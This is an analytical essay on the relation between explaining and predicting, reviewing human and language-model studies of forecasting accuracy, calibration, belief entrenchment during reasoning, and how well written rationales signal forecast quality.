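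Those studies mostly compared experts with formulas. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) instead examined what happens when people can see a formula's answer and change it, using more than 60,000 demand forecasts from four supply-chain companies. Staff routinely adjusted a computer's figures. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, probably because staff were too optimistic about sales. Large adjustments may usually follow definite news, such as a planned promotion, which is the business equivalent of a broken leg. Many of the small ones were probably made for no important reason.

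### Are explaining and predicting the same achievement?

A broken leg both explains why the professor stayed at home and lets someone predict it. The philosopher Carl Hempel thought explanation and prediction always went together. In a 1948 paper with Paul Oppenheim, he argued that to explain an event is to derive it from general laws and the conditions beforehand. Anyone who had made the same derivation earlier would have predicted the event, so explanation and prediction differ only in whether the derivation comes before or after the outcome.

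Michael Scriven, another philosopher, replied in 1959 that people explain many things they could not have predicted. His best-known example is paresis, a brain disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in a small minority of them. Syphilis explains why a patient has paresis, but a doctor who sees a patient with untreated syphilis should predict that paresis will not develop.

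Hempel answered that syphilis is only part of the explanation, because it doesn't explain why this patient developed paresis when most others with syphilis did not. By his standard, a complete explanation would have allowed a prediction, but people hardly ever have one. The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as an explanation. A forecaster can accept either view, since both imply that explanations people ordinarily find satisfactory may not support a confident forecast. Paresis is also an extreme version of the default example, because syphilis raises the probability of paresis but leaves it low.

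It is less controversial that we can predict an event without explaining it. A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not cause it. Hempel was less sure of the half of his theory that says every adequate prediction could also serve as an explanation. He discussed the white spots inside the cheeks that reliably appear before the other symptoms of measles but do not explain them.

The statistician Galit Shmueli made a related argument about formulas in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010). She divides the expected error of a prediction into three parts:

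$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{estimation variance}$$

Noise is chance variation in the outcome, which no formula can remove. Bias is the error from having the wrong formula, and estimation variance is the error from fitting a formula's weights to a limited sample. Researchers who want to explain something try to remove bias by including every real cause. Someone who wants to predict needs to keep the sum of bias and estimation variance low, and leaving out a real cause can lower that sum.

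For example, suppose that a cause changes an outcome by 0.1 for each standard deviation of the cause (a typical difference between cases), that everything else makes the outcome vary with a standard deviation of 1, and that there are 25 past cases. Leaving the cause out adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the expected squared error. Including it means estimating its effect from 25 cases, which adds about 1/25, or 0.04, so the formula that omits the cause predicts better even though it is false. With 1,000 cases, estimation adds only 0.001, and the true formula predicts better. An expert who accounts for every real cause may therefore be right about all of them and still predict worse than someone who ignores the small ones.

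### The Fragile Families Challenge

Allport's claim that a person's future would be predictable if all the causes were known can't be tested, but researchers have tested how well people's futures can be predicted when a great deal is known. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest based on a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Social scientists had already used the study in hundreds of papers. The organisers gave 160 teams data on more than 4,000 families, with almost 13,000 variables for each, from the child's birth to age 9. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship, and whether the family had been evicted.

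For half of the families, the teams could see the outcomes and train their methods on them. The organisers scored predictions for families whose outcomes the teams had not seen:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared errors of the predictions}}{\text{sum of squared errors from always predicting the average}}$$

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple formula did almost as well with four variables: the mother's race, her education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams' predictions were much closer to one another than to what happened, so the teams had apparently found the same limited information using different methods.

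Despite this result, these lives may still have been predictable in principle. The surveys may have missed important causes, a few thousand families is a small sample for learning complicated patterns, and a lot can happen in six years. Many teams also relied on general machine-learning methods instead of theories about families. Still, anyone who explains a child's grades by the child's background is using the kind of information that left most of the variation unpredicted. Much of the same background could also have been used to explain a different outcome.

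### Language models that define a concept and misapply it

A language model's training text may have included both the causal explanation and the base rate, but the model may still not apply them to a case.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then failed to complete a poem in that scheme. When asked whether its own words rhymed, it correctly answered that they did not. The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example of the concept and 40% of the time at editing one.

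The models gave the wrong answer about 27% of the time when asked to recognise examples. Mancoridis and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 0.55 because they doubled the error rate on these yes-or-no questions so that guessing would score 1.

The name comes from Potemkin villages, impressive façades with nothing behind them. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will both define it and write it wrongly, so asking for the definition is a good test. A model may define a haiku correctly and still write one wrongly. However, the comparison partly assumes that people who can define a concept can also apply it, and a person who can define the sunk cost fallacy may still fail to spot it in a Reddit post. Mancoridis and colleagues hired behavioural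 scientists to label the posts they used.

The study gives reason not to treat a good explanation of inflation or deterrence as proof that a model can apply the idea to a particular country. None of the tasks concerned the future, so the study does not measure forecasting. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the failure rates may have fallen since.

### Knowing how an algorithm works and predicting its results

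In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026) asked eight language models to predict the accuracy of four well-known algorithms that try to work out from data which variables cause which. They ran each algorithm 100 times on each of 13 datasets and measured its accuracy in four ways, such as the share of true causal links it found. The models predicted a range for each measure, and these ranges contained the true average only 15.9% of the time.

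| Source of the ranges | Share that contained the true average |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.4% |
| Random ranges | 36.5% |
| Simple rule based on earlier published results | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.4% |
| Average of the eight models | 15.9% |

Venkatesh and colleagues call this algorithmic blindness and conclude that most models did worse than random guessing. Most models did score lower, but the scoring method favors wide ranges. A range covering the whole scale would always contain the answer, while a narrow range that just missed it would count as a failure. Random ranges on a scale from 0 to 1 cover a third of it on average, so they contain many answers without being informative. The comparison may therefore make the models look worse than they were, though an accuracy of 15.9% is still poor for ranges meant to guide a choice of algorithm.

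The models did better on well-known datasets (17.7%) than on new ones the researchers generated (11.7%). On the new datasets, the figure fell from 20.3% with 12 variables to 6.2% with 60. Venkatesh and colleagues take this as a sign that the models partly remembered published results instead of working out what each algorithm would do. Claude, however, did better on the new datasets overall.

The study assumes that the models know how the algorithms work, and measures only how well they predict the algorithms' performance. It fits the default example because a model that knows how an algorithm works may be able to tell that more variables will make its task harder, but not how much accuracy it will lose. The results apply only to models that have to guess without tools, since a system that can run code could run the algorithm.

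### False memories of similar events

The quality of a base rate depends on the past cases used to calculate it, and a language model without a search tool has to recall those cases from memory. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) examined whether errors in recall correlate with errors in forecasts. They tested how well four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, remembered 1,300 events from the prediction market Polymarket that had ended before 2025, and collected the same models' forecasts for later events. For each forecast, they found the ten most similar past events and checked how well the model remembered them.

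Small errors in a model's memories of similar events made no detectable difference to its forecasts. For example, one model correctly recalled that Anna Sawai had won an Emmy but dated the ceremony 22 September instead of 15 September. Forecasts were much worse when the model remembered the wrong outcome. Compared with recalling an event with minor errors, the squared error of the forecast was about 0.02 higher for each of the ten events whose outcome the model misremembered, and about 0.007 higher for each event it didn't remember at all. Confidently remembering something false therefore seems to be worse for a forecast than remembering nothing.

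Bhaskara and colleagues compared models answering the same question, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the result. But a model trained on more text about a subject might both remember its past better and forecast it better, without one causing the other. Some of the questions were still open, and for these they measured how far a forecast was from the market price, not from the outcome. Of the three studies, this is the only one about forecasts of public events, and its models had no search tool. A system that looks up the past cases should be able to correct many of these mistakes before forecasting.

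### Predicting results without explaining them

A small model has shown the reverse pattern, predicting as well as an expert without offering any explanation. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) trained a version of GPT-2, an OpenAI design from 2019, only on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022. This version has 124 million adjustable numbers, and today's leading models are thousands of times larger. They tested it on BrainBench, a set of 200 summaries of studies published in 2023, each paired with a version in which neuroscientists have changed the result, for example from a decrease to an increase. The task is to pick the real summary.

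The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each token in the two versions, given the preceding text, and counted the less surprising version as its answer. The model was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A general GPT-2 trained further on the same papers scored 63.5%, and 171 human experts scored 63.4%. Much larger language models scored about 15 percentage points higher than the small one, so the extra size and training data helped too.

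A second study, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (Luo, Ramscar and Love, 2024), trained models on the same papers with every character in reverse order, and reversed the test in the same way. No human expert could learn neuroscience like this, but the models did as well as those trained on normal text, and the largest models of both kinds beat the experts.

These results show that a model can predict findings at an expert's level from patterns in the literature, without producing a causal account that a person could recognise. The model may still have learned something about how the brain works, because reversing the text keeps all of its information. Picking between two finished summaries is also much easier than forecasting a result from scratch. One summary contains the true result, and the other may contain small signs of editing, such as a changed result that fits slightly less well with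 the sentences around it. A model that measures how surprising each word is might detect these signs better than a person does.

The models also had difficulty with different questions than the experts did. On average, question difficulty had a correlation of 0.69 between one model and another, but only 0.09 between a model and the experts. An expert therefore could not use their own sense of which results were easy to predict to decide when to trust such a model.

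## How giving reasons changes confidence and accuracy

The small neuroscience models predicted results without giving reasons, but experts and most language models give them. Working out reasons might improve a forecast by exposing a mistake, or it might only make the forecaster more confident. Psychologists first noticed the second possibility when they gave people more and more material to build an explanation from.

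### More information, more confidence

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 judges, eight of them clinical psychologists, the life story of a young man in four instalments. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him and said how likely each answer was to be right. A judge who guessed at random would have got 20% right on average.

| Instalment | Answers correct | Average confidence |
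|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 33% |
| 2 | 23% | 39% |
| 3 | 28% | 46% |
| 4 | 28% | 53% |

Paul Slovic, who had studied the two stockbrokers, found the same pattern in horse racing and described it in a 1973 talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*. Eight expert handicappers, who assess racehorses' chances for betting, chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 facts they would most like to have from a list of 88 about each horse and its past races. They then predicted the results of real past races with each amount of information.

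The handicappers picked the winner 17% of the time whether they had five, ten or 40 facts, according to the online chapter *Additional information*. But they expected to be right 19% of the time with five facts, 24% with ten and more than 30% with 40. Slovic reports, in an account partly reprinted in Big Al's *Study of Horse Handicappers* (2020), that three of the eight became less accurate with more information, two improved and three stayed about the same, but all eight became more confident. They also became less consistent, changing their rankings more when they judged the same race a second time.

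Neither Oskamp nor Slovic asked the judges for written reasons. The judges may have grown confident because each new fact fitted the story they already had, or because they assumed that 40 facts must be better than five. In a 1986 experiment that asked people for a range around each estimate, however, more information improved the estimates and led people to give wider ranges, so overconfidence fell.

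### Reasons for and against

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested how listing reasons affects confidence and accuracy. They asked 68 people ten general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For ten more questions, the same people had to list every reason they could think of for and against each answer before choosing one. When they didn't list reasons, their average confidence was 72% and 63% of their answers were right. When they did, their average confidence was 70% and 67% were right. Overconfidence fell from about nine percentage points to three, and the Brier score improved from 0.246 to 0.209.

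In a second experiment, people chose an answer, then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each, and then stated their confidence. The calibration error in the table is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

| Reasons written | Overconfidence, without and with reasons (percentage points) | Calibration error, without and with reasons |
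|---|---|---|
| One for the chosen answer | 9.8, 9.4 | 0.020, 0.018 |
| One against it | 7.4, 5.2 | 0.015, 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7, 5.7 | 0.012, 0.006 |

Writing a supporting reason made almost no difference. Koriat and colleagues infer that people already think of supporting reasons without being asked. The improvement in calibration was statistically significant only in the group that wrote only opposing reasons. But calibration error fell by the same 0.006 in the group that wrote both kinds, so the experiment can't show that an opposing reason works better on its own. Another 44 people, who wrote a reason for each answer before choosing, did not improve.

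People also found it hard to produce opposing reasons. Koriat and colleagues excluded 11 of the 66 people in that group because they wrote only or mostly supporting reasons, although the improvement remained when the analysis included them.

In the first experiment, everyone rated how strong each reason was, and these ratings suggest why people are overconfident. Confidence in an answer correlated at 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for it, and at about zero with the strength of reasons against it or for the other answer. Even people who had just written down the opposing case based their confidence on the supporting one. Listing objections seems to have lowered their confidence generally, without helping them see which answers had the most serious objections.

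### Basketball and gut feelings

People may partly remember the answers to general-knowledge questions, but not the outcomes of events that haven't happened yet. In 1999 the psychologists Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine asked self-described basketball experts to predict eight games in an American college tournament. According to *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful*, one group had to analyse each game and list three reasons for their prediction, while the other had to go with their gut feelings. The people who gave reasons were right 65.2% of the time, compared with 70.4% for those who didn't. Always picking the betting market's favourite was right 78.1% of the time.

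Halberstadt and Levine suggested that people who look for reasons think of specific facts, then rely on these instead of a team's overall record. A related study of tournament predictions by Tina Kiesler and colleagues supports this. Accuracy rose with scores on a 25-question test of basketball knowledge up to a point, then fell, and the most knowledgeable people predicted worst. The reasons they gave relied more on specific facts and less on base rates.

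However, the difference of 5.2 percentage points is less than half a game out of eight. Langbehn (2023), in *No Evidence That Reasoned Analysis Impairs the Accuracy*, tried to reproduce it in five experiments and found no advantage for gut feelings. Giving reasons didn't reliably change confidence either. Although this is a master's thesis, its five null results outweigh one small effect. It is probably safest to assume that listing reasons has little effect on the accuracy of sports forecasts in either direction.

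There is better evidence that thinking in detail can make predictions worse. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Deciding How to Bet, Less Detailed Information May Be Better* describes Suk and colleagues' analysis of 1.9 billion sports bets. People who bet on the exact score were worse at predicting the winner than people who bet only on a win, loss or tie. These bettors chose their own type of bet, but the result was the same in laboratory studies that assigned it. People who predicted only the winner relied on general information, such as a team's recent results, while considering its defence, offence and coaching did not improve predictions. Kelly, in *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse*, also finds that asking for detail changes which information people use, and that this harms predictions for some games but not others.

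In *Going with your Gut*, Singleton, Reade and Brown followed 150 people who each forecast all 380 English Premier League matches in a season. Forecasts that people revised before the match tended to do worse, and when people changed the number of goals they predicted, they generally changed it by too much.

### How reasons could mislead

Koriat and colleagues attribute this to selective search. Once people lean towards an answer, they look for supporting reasons and find them, because almost any answer has some. The number they find therefore depends on how hard they looked as well as on whether the answer is right.

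People may also mistake coherence for evidence. A horse's recent wins, prize money and finishing times seem to confirm one another, but they overlap, like the two newspaper reports that relied on the same official. Adding steps to a causal story can make it more convincing, because each step makes the next seem natural, even though the whole story becomes less likely. Suppose an analyst predicts that a government's coalition partner will leave, the government will then lose a confidence vote, and the president will then call an election. If each step has an 80% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole sequence has only a 51% chance. In Tetlock's study, the experts with one big theory were especially good at telling such stories.

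Halberstadt and Levine's other explanation was that people who have to justify a forecast may give too much weight to knowledge that is easy to put into words. An injury to a team's best player, for example, is easier to give as a written reason than an overall impression from watching the team for years. This explanation would also fit the dermatologists who diagnosed less accurately after reading a list of features. It is plausible for skills that people practise with quick feedback, but Langbehn's results give little reason to think it matters much in sports forecasting. Langbehn notes that most of the evidence for gut feelings comes from matters of taste, where nobody can check the answer.

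Reasoning can also improve accuracy when it leads people to look for more information. In the three studies of *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, people who were more willing to consider that they might be wrong made better estimates because they collected more information before answering. More information had not helped Slovic's handicappers, but it helped these people, presumably because what they collected was more relevant to the outcome than what they already had.

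### Do language models argue themselves into their first view?

Language models could have the same problem, since each sentence they write becomes part of the input for the next. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule from probability theory to measure this problem. A forecaster's probability may change a lot as evidence arrives, but the forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of the change.

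Suppose someone gives a treaty a 60% chance and is waiting for a vote in parliament. The vote has a 60% chance of passing. The forecast would rise to 80% if it passes and fall to 30% if it fails. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%, the same as today's forecast. If the average were 70%, the forecaster should already be saying 70%. A sequence of forecasts is called a martingale if the weighted average of the possible next forecasts always equals the current one.

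To test for it, He and colleagues compare a model's probability before and after a step of reasoning over many questions, and fit a straight line:

$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = \beta_0 + M\,b_{\text{before}} + \varepsilon$$

Here *b* is the probability, *β₀* is a constant, *ε* is the part of the change that the line doesn't explain, and the slope *M* is the Martingale Score. Writing Δ*b* for the change, the slope is

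$$M = \frac{\text{Cov}(\Delta b,\; b_{\text{before}})}{\text{Var}(b_{\text{before}})}$$

*M* is zero if the starting probability does not predict the change. If *M* is 0.04, the gap between a forecast that starts at 90% and one that starts at 10% widens by about three percentage points with every step, a pattern that He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, answered questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. A separate model read each step of their reasoning and estimated the probability that the step implied. The averages below are for all six models when they reasoned step by step.

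| Instruction to the model | Average Martingale Score on forecasting questions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.031 |
| Consider that you may be wrong | 0.018 |
| Argue only for your existing belief | 0.062 |

With step-by-step reasoning, the entrenchment score was positive in all 18 combinations of model and instruction, and statistically significant in 15. When two copies of a model debated each other, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero, but these estimates were much less precise, so some entrenchment could have gone undetected. Step-by-step reasoning produced more entrenchment in arguments about values (0.103 on average) and in predicting which research papers a conference would accept (0.086) than in forecasting (0.037).

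Greater entrenchment was associated with worse forecasts. Among the step-by-step setups, an entrenchment score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, the result of always forecasting 50%, while an entrenchment score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score worse than 0.25. The association remained when He and colleagues accounted for differences such as the choice of model and instruction, but they did not find it for the conference papers.

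But a predictable change can still improve a forecast. If a model is too cautious and gives 60% to events that happen 70% of the time, its forecasts will improve if it predictably moves towards 70%. In tests by He and colleagues, reasoning moved the models' probabilities slightly closer to the outcomes on average, even though the models were somewhat entrenched. These models are also old, and DeepSeek R1, which its developers had trained to reason through trial and error, was clearly less entrenched than the others.

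### Forecasts with and without written reasoning

A more direct test is to make a model answer before it writes any reasoning, then compare that answer with its final one. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) did this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, using Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model trained for forecasting, which read news articles and answered open-ended questions about future events. The immediate answer matched the final one 67% of the time. Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points and left the model's confidence unchanged.

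Reasoning apparently changed up to a third of the answers, but most of the changes either replaced one wrong answer with another or cancelled out. When Sarfati and colleagues used the spread of the immediate answers to decide which questions needed full reasoning, the model wrote 30% to 47% less text without losing accuracy. Its training on forecasting may have made its first answers unusually good, so a general model could gain more from reasoning.

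On other tests, the gain from reasoning has varied with the model. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tests how well models predict which research ideas will succeed. The version of Qwen3, an open-weight model, that was trained to reason was about five percentage points more accurate than the version that wasn't. GPT-5 improved with a larger reasoning budget, but each increase helped less. The accuracy of Llama 3.1, an older model not trained to reason, fell from 30.0% to 27.4% when the prompt told it to reason first. On another set of questions, however, reasoning raised Llama's accuracy from 12.8% to 36.3%, so the drop may be due more to that test than to the model.

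*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect, but of a different kind. In the paper's system, GPT-5.1 first searches the web and forecasts a question along with several related ones, such as whether a candidate will win by at least 1% and by at least 5%. For each question, it writes a brief explanation, up to five reasons for "yes", up to five for "no", and the main uncertainties. A smaller model then reads all the forecasts and reasons and produces a revised probability.

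The smaller model's revised forecasts had a Brier score 9.3% better than GPT-5.1's. When Yuan and colleagues removed only the written reasoning from the smaller model's input, the improvement shrank to 2.7%. GPT-5.1 still searched and reasoned before forecasting, and the smaller model still saw the questions and GPT-5.1's probabilities. The comparison therefore measures how much the smaller model gained from reading GPT-5.1's reasoning, not how much GPT-5.1 itself gained from reasoning.

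The smaller model answered only "yes" or "no", without writing any reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues calculated its forecast from the probabilities it gave to those two words. The reasons it read contained facts from the web search, so it may have benefited from the facts, the arguments or both. The related questions mattered less, since the improvement was almost as large, at 8.9%, when the model read ten separate attempts at the same question instead.

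### Longer reasoning and calibration

Several groups have tested whether letting a model reason for longer makes it overconfident. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tests models on questions from the prediction market Kalshi. The worst-calibrated model was GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting. When the models gave a confidence above 90%, they were wrong 20% to 30% of the time. The paper suggests that long reasoning adds arguments for the model's first hypothesis, but the models it compares differ in much more than how long they reason.

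Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, varied the reasoning budget of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They propose that a model's first few words commit it to a hypothesis, that later text tends to agree with those words, and that this agreement raises the model's confidence. Their data hardly support the idea, since the calibration error on 47 trick questions fell from 0.104 with a light budget to 0.050 with a medium one and 0.015 with a heavy one. They also report that confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every budget, which is impossible with errors that small if both figures describe the same answers.

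Other results suggest that reasoning can improve calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that models trained to reason were better calibrated than similar models without that training, and that the difference was greater for larger models. Forcing a model to continue past the point where it would have stopped did not reliably improve calibration further. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found reasoning models well calibrated on two older tests but poorly calibrated on three others, so good calibration on familiar questions doesn't guarantee it on new ones. Most of these tests used questions with known answers, and few studies have tested how longer reasoning affects the calibration of forecasts.

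Longer reasoning doesn't by itself seem to improve forecasts much. Reasoning is most likely to help when it adds something the first answer lacked, such as a fact from a search, a calculation or a serious objection. A model that has no new information and only argues for its first answer is more likely to become more confident in that answer than to correct it.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, separates these effects by measuring confidence in two ways. The first is the probability that a model gives to the words of its answer. Reasoning usually made this measure worse calibrated, in one case raising the calibration error from 0.047 to 0.200. Once the model has written an argument for an answer, it gives that answer a high probability, whether or not the argument is sound. The second measure is how often the model gives the same answer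 when it starts over. Reasoning improved the calibration of this measure in all 16 comparisons, probably because a weak argument is less likely to lead to the same answer every time.

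## Whether better explanations come with better forecasts

Writing out the reasons for a forecast usually does little to improve its accuracy, but the reasons may still help someone else decide whether to believe it. They help only if better explanations tend to come with better forecasts.

### Sixty patterns in tournament rationales

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, by Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, uses forecasts from a tournament on world politics that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. One question was whether six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 2014. Forecasters gave probabilities and could add a written rationale to each. The researchers kept each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words. That left 55,463 rationales, half of them no longer than 35 words.

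The researchers described 60 patterns that a rationale might contain. "Statistical reasoning", for example, covers the use of past data and base rates, while "simplification bias" means reducing a complicated situation to a simple one. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, read each rationale with its question and forecast, then rated every pattern 0 if absent, 1 if the evidence for it was partial and 2 if the evidence was clear. A statistical procedure found the weights that best predicted accuracy, setting the weights of unhelpful patterns to zero. The researchers scored each rationale using weights fitted to other questions, so the outcome of its own question could not affect the score.

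Some questions are much easier than others, so the researchers compared each forecast with the crowd's:

$$\text{accuracy of a forecast} = (c - y)^2 - (p - y)^2$$

Here *p* and *y* are the forecast and the outcome, as in the Brier score, and *c* is the median of the previous 11 forecasts from other people on the same question. The result is positive if the forecaster did better than the crowd. To measure a person's accuracy over a season, the researchers averaged how much better or worse the person did than others on the same questions. They did this for 1,770 cases in which someone wrote at least ten usable rationales in a season.

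The explanation score correlated with accuracy at 0.19 across individual forecasts and 0.51 across forecasters. Scores from older methods of text analysis, which mostly count types of words, correlated with accuracy at 0.06 and 0.39.

### Why the figure for single forecasts is low

Luck would keep the correlation of 0.19 low even if the score were a very good guide to skill. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and a careful forecaster says 10% while a careless one says 40%. If the event doesn't happen, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.16, so the careful forecaster does better. But one time in ten the event does happen, the errors are 0.81 and 0.36, and the careless forecaster does much better.

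Much of this luck cancels out over many forecasts. If an explanation score has a correlation of *ρ* with a forecaster's real skill, its correlation with average results over *n* forecasts is roughly

$$r = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + v/n}}$$

where *v* is the variance due to luck in a single result, divided by the variance in skill. With invented values of 0.6 for *ρ* and 9 for *v*, the correlation is 0.19 for one forecast and 0.50 for an average of 20. These are close to the two real figures, so a single underlying link could produce both. The real comparison is less tidy, because averaging also makes the explanation scores more reliable, and the measure for forecasters rewards people who updated their forecasts later.

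It is more useful to compare the explanation score with other information someone might have about a forecaster. Karvetski and colleagues fitted the weights on one season and tested them on the next. The table shows average correlations with accuracy. The correlation for update size is shown without its sign, because better forecasters make smaller updates.

| Information | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
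|---|---|---|
| Explanation score | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Average size of updates | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Length of rationales | 0.03 | 0.30 |

No measure predicted the accuracy of a single forecast well, though the explanation score did slightly better than the forecaster's track record. The track record was clearly better for judging a forecaster overall, so the explanation score is most useful for forecasters who don't have a track record yet.

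### Bad forecasts are easier to spot than good ones

The researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by explanation score. In the lowest group, the average forecast was worse than the crowd's by 0.13 on the Brier scale. By the third group, the deficit had shrunk to 0.04. After that, accuracy improved by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. Among forecasters, accuracy kept rising across the whole range of scores, but again most steeply at the bottom.

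When the researchers took the first 30 forecasts on each question and kept only the 10 or 20 whose explanations scored highest, the median was hardly better than the median of all 30. Extreme forecasts barely affect a median, so removing the worst ones changes it little. Choosing forecasters by the quality of their explanations over a whole season worked better.

Explanations for bad forecasts tended to contain gut feelings, vague generalities, one-sided evidence and extreme confidence, while those for good forecasts tended to contain verifiable facts, concrete detail and attention to how much time was left. In both formulas, the largest positive weight was on whether the explanation's wording matched the stated probability. A forecaster who calls an event unlikely but gives it a 70% chance would do badly on this measure even with a good argument.

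The weights of individual patterns should be interpreted with some caution because many of the patterns overlap. For instance, extreme confidence had a negative weight, but calling an outcome inevitable or impossible had a positive one.

### Causal reasoning and displays of expertise

Causal reasoning appeared in 77% of the rationales and statistical reasoning in 19%. A rationale counted as causal if it named at least one driver of the outcome and clearly used it in the forecast. The researchers had expected causal reasoning to make no difference to accuracy, because it comes easily to people and is not necessarily accurate. They had expected forecasts to be better when the rationale showed advanced knowledge of the subject.

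Neither pattern correlated negatively with accuracy, but causal reasoning had small negative weights in the fitted formulas. Its weight was −0.003 in the formula for single forecasts, where the largest positive weight was 0.023, and −0.010 in the formula for forecasters, where the largest was 0.046. Subject expertise had no weight in either formula. Once a reader knows whether a rationale is factual, concrete and consistent with the forecast it supports, evidence of causal reasoning or expertise apparently adds nothing useful.

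This doesn't show that causal knowledge is useless, because a pattern that appears in most rationales can't distinguish good forecasts from bad ones very well. GPT-4o could also judge only the expertise a forecaster showed in a few lines, which may not reflect how much they had. The weights don't show that statistical reasoning is a better sign of a good forecast either, since its weight was only 0.001 in both formulas. Some recommended techniques were too rare to test. For example, fewer than 1% of rationales broke the question into parts and estimated each one separately.

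A randomised experiment within the tournament offers some evidence on whether better explanations cause better forecasts. The organisers assigned some forecasters to a course on probability that covered base rates and common biases. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 newcomers who took it with 199 who received no training. The trained group wrote longer rationales, which contained more statistical reasoning and more facts even after the researchers adjusted for length. Yet the two groups were almost equally accurate. The comparison is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but people can evidently learn to write like good forecasters without forecasting noticeably better.

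The scores also depend on how the researchers ask for them. The results changed considerably when they rescored 500 rationales with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, and with GPT-4o, asking about one pattern at a time. GPT-4o reported a clear mismatch between words and forecast in 497 of the 500, apparently because it had no other patterns for contrast. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of GPT-4o with the original method made much less difference, with correlations of 0.15 for single forecasts and 0.54 for forecasters.

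### How readers judge explanations

Most people who receive an explanation just read it and form an impression. In the last season of the tournament, forecasters on a second platform read some of the rationales and rated their usefulness from 1 to 5, using a checklist from the tournament's training. The raters had already forecast the same questions, so they knew the subjects. Karvetski and colleagues analysed 5,190 rationales with at least three ratings each.

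The average rating of a rationale correlated with the accuracy of a single forecast at only 0.07, compared with 0.23 for the explanation score on the same rationales. The ratings were more useful for judging forecasters, where their correlation with accuracy was 0.40. The explanation score's correlation was 0.50, but chance could explain the difference between the two.

Two readers' ratings correlated at only 0.33 on average. But each rationale had about 11 ratings on average, and at that level of agreement, the averages from two separate groups of 11 readers would correlate at about 0.84. Disagreement among readers therefore can't be the main reason the average rating predicted so little.

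A better explanation is that readers misjudged which features of a rationale signal accuracy, and how strongly. Their ratings correlated at 0.62 with length (measured as the square root of the word count), which had almost no relation to forecast accuracy. They also strongly preferred rationales full of facts, which are a good sign but deserved far less weight. They gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, the strongest warning sign in the corresponding formula for accuracy. Like the doctors in the Hodgkin's study, they often noticed the right features but combined them badly.

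The comparison was somewhat unfair to the readers. The formula's weights came from the outcomes of three earlier seasons, while the readers had only a checklist. GPT-4o also had each forecast's probability. The readers had only the text, so they couldn't check whether it matched the probability, and a match was the formula's strongest sign of a good forecast. GPT-4o's training data might also have included the outcomes of some of these events.

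A second dataset removes the last of these problems. More than 3,000 people forecast quantities by giving three points on a range for each question. The questions resolved in the summer of 2025, and GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so the answers could not have been in it. This time readers rated how much each rationale helped them update their own forecasts. The researchers applied the formula from the first tournament without refitting it.

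| Correlation with accuracy | Explanation score | Readers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First tournament, single forecasts | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| First tournament, forecasters | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Second dataset, single forecasts | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Second dataset, forecasters | 0.46 | 0.33 |

The explanation score also worked well on new people and new questions, so memory is unlikely to explain the original result. But this time the readers did slightly better than the formula on single forecasts, although their ratings still correlated with length (0.53). Among the higher-rated rationales, the readers' ratings still distinguished better forecasts from worse ones, while the formula helped little.

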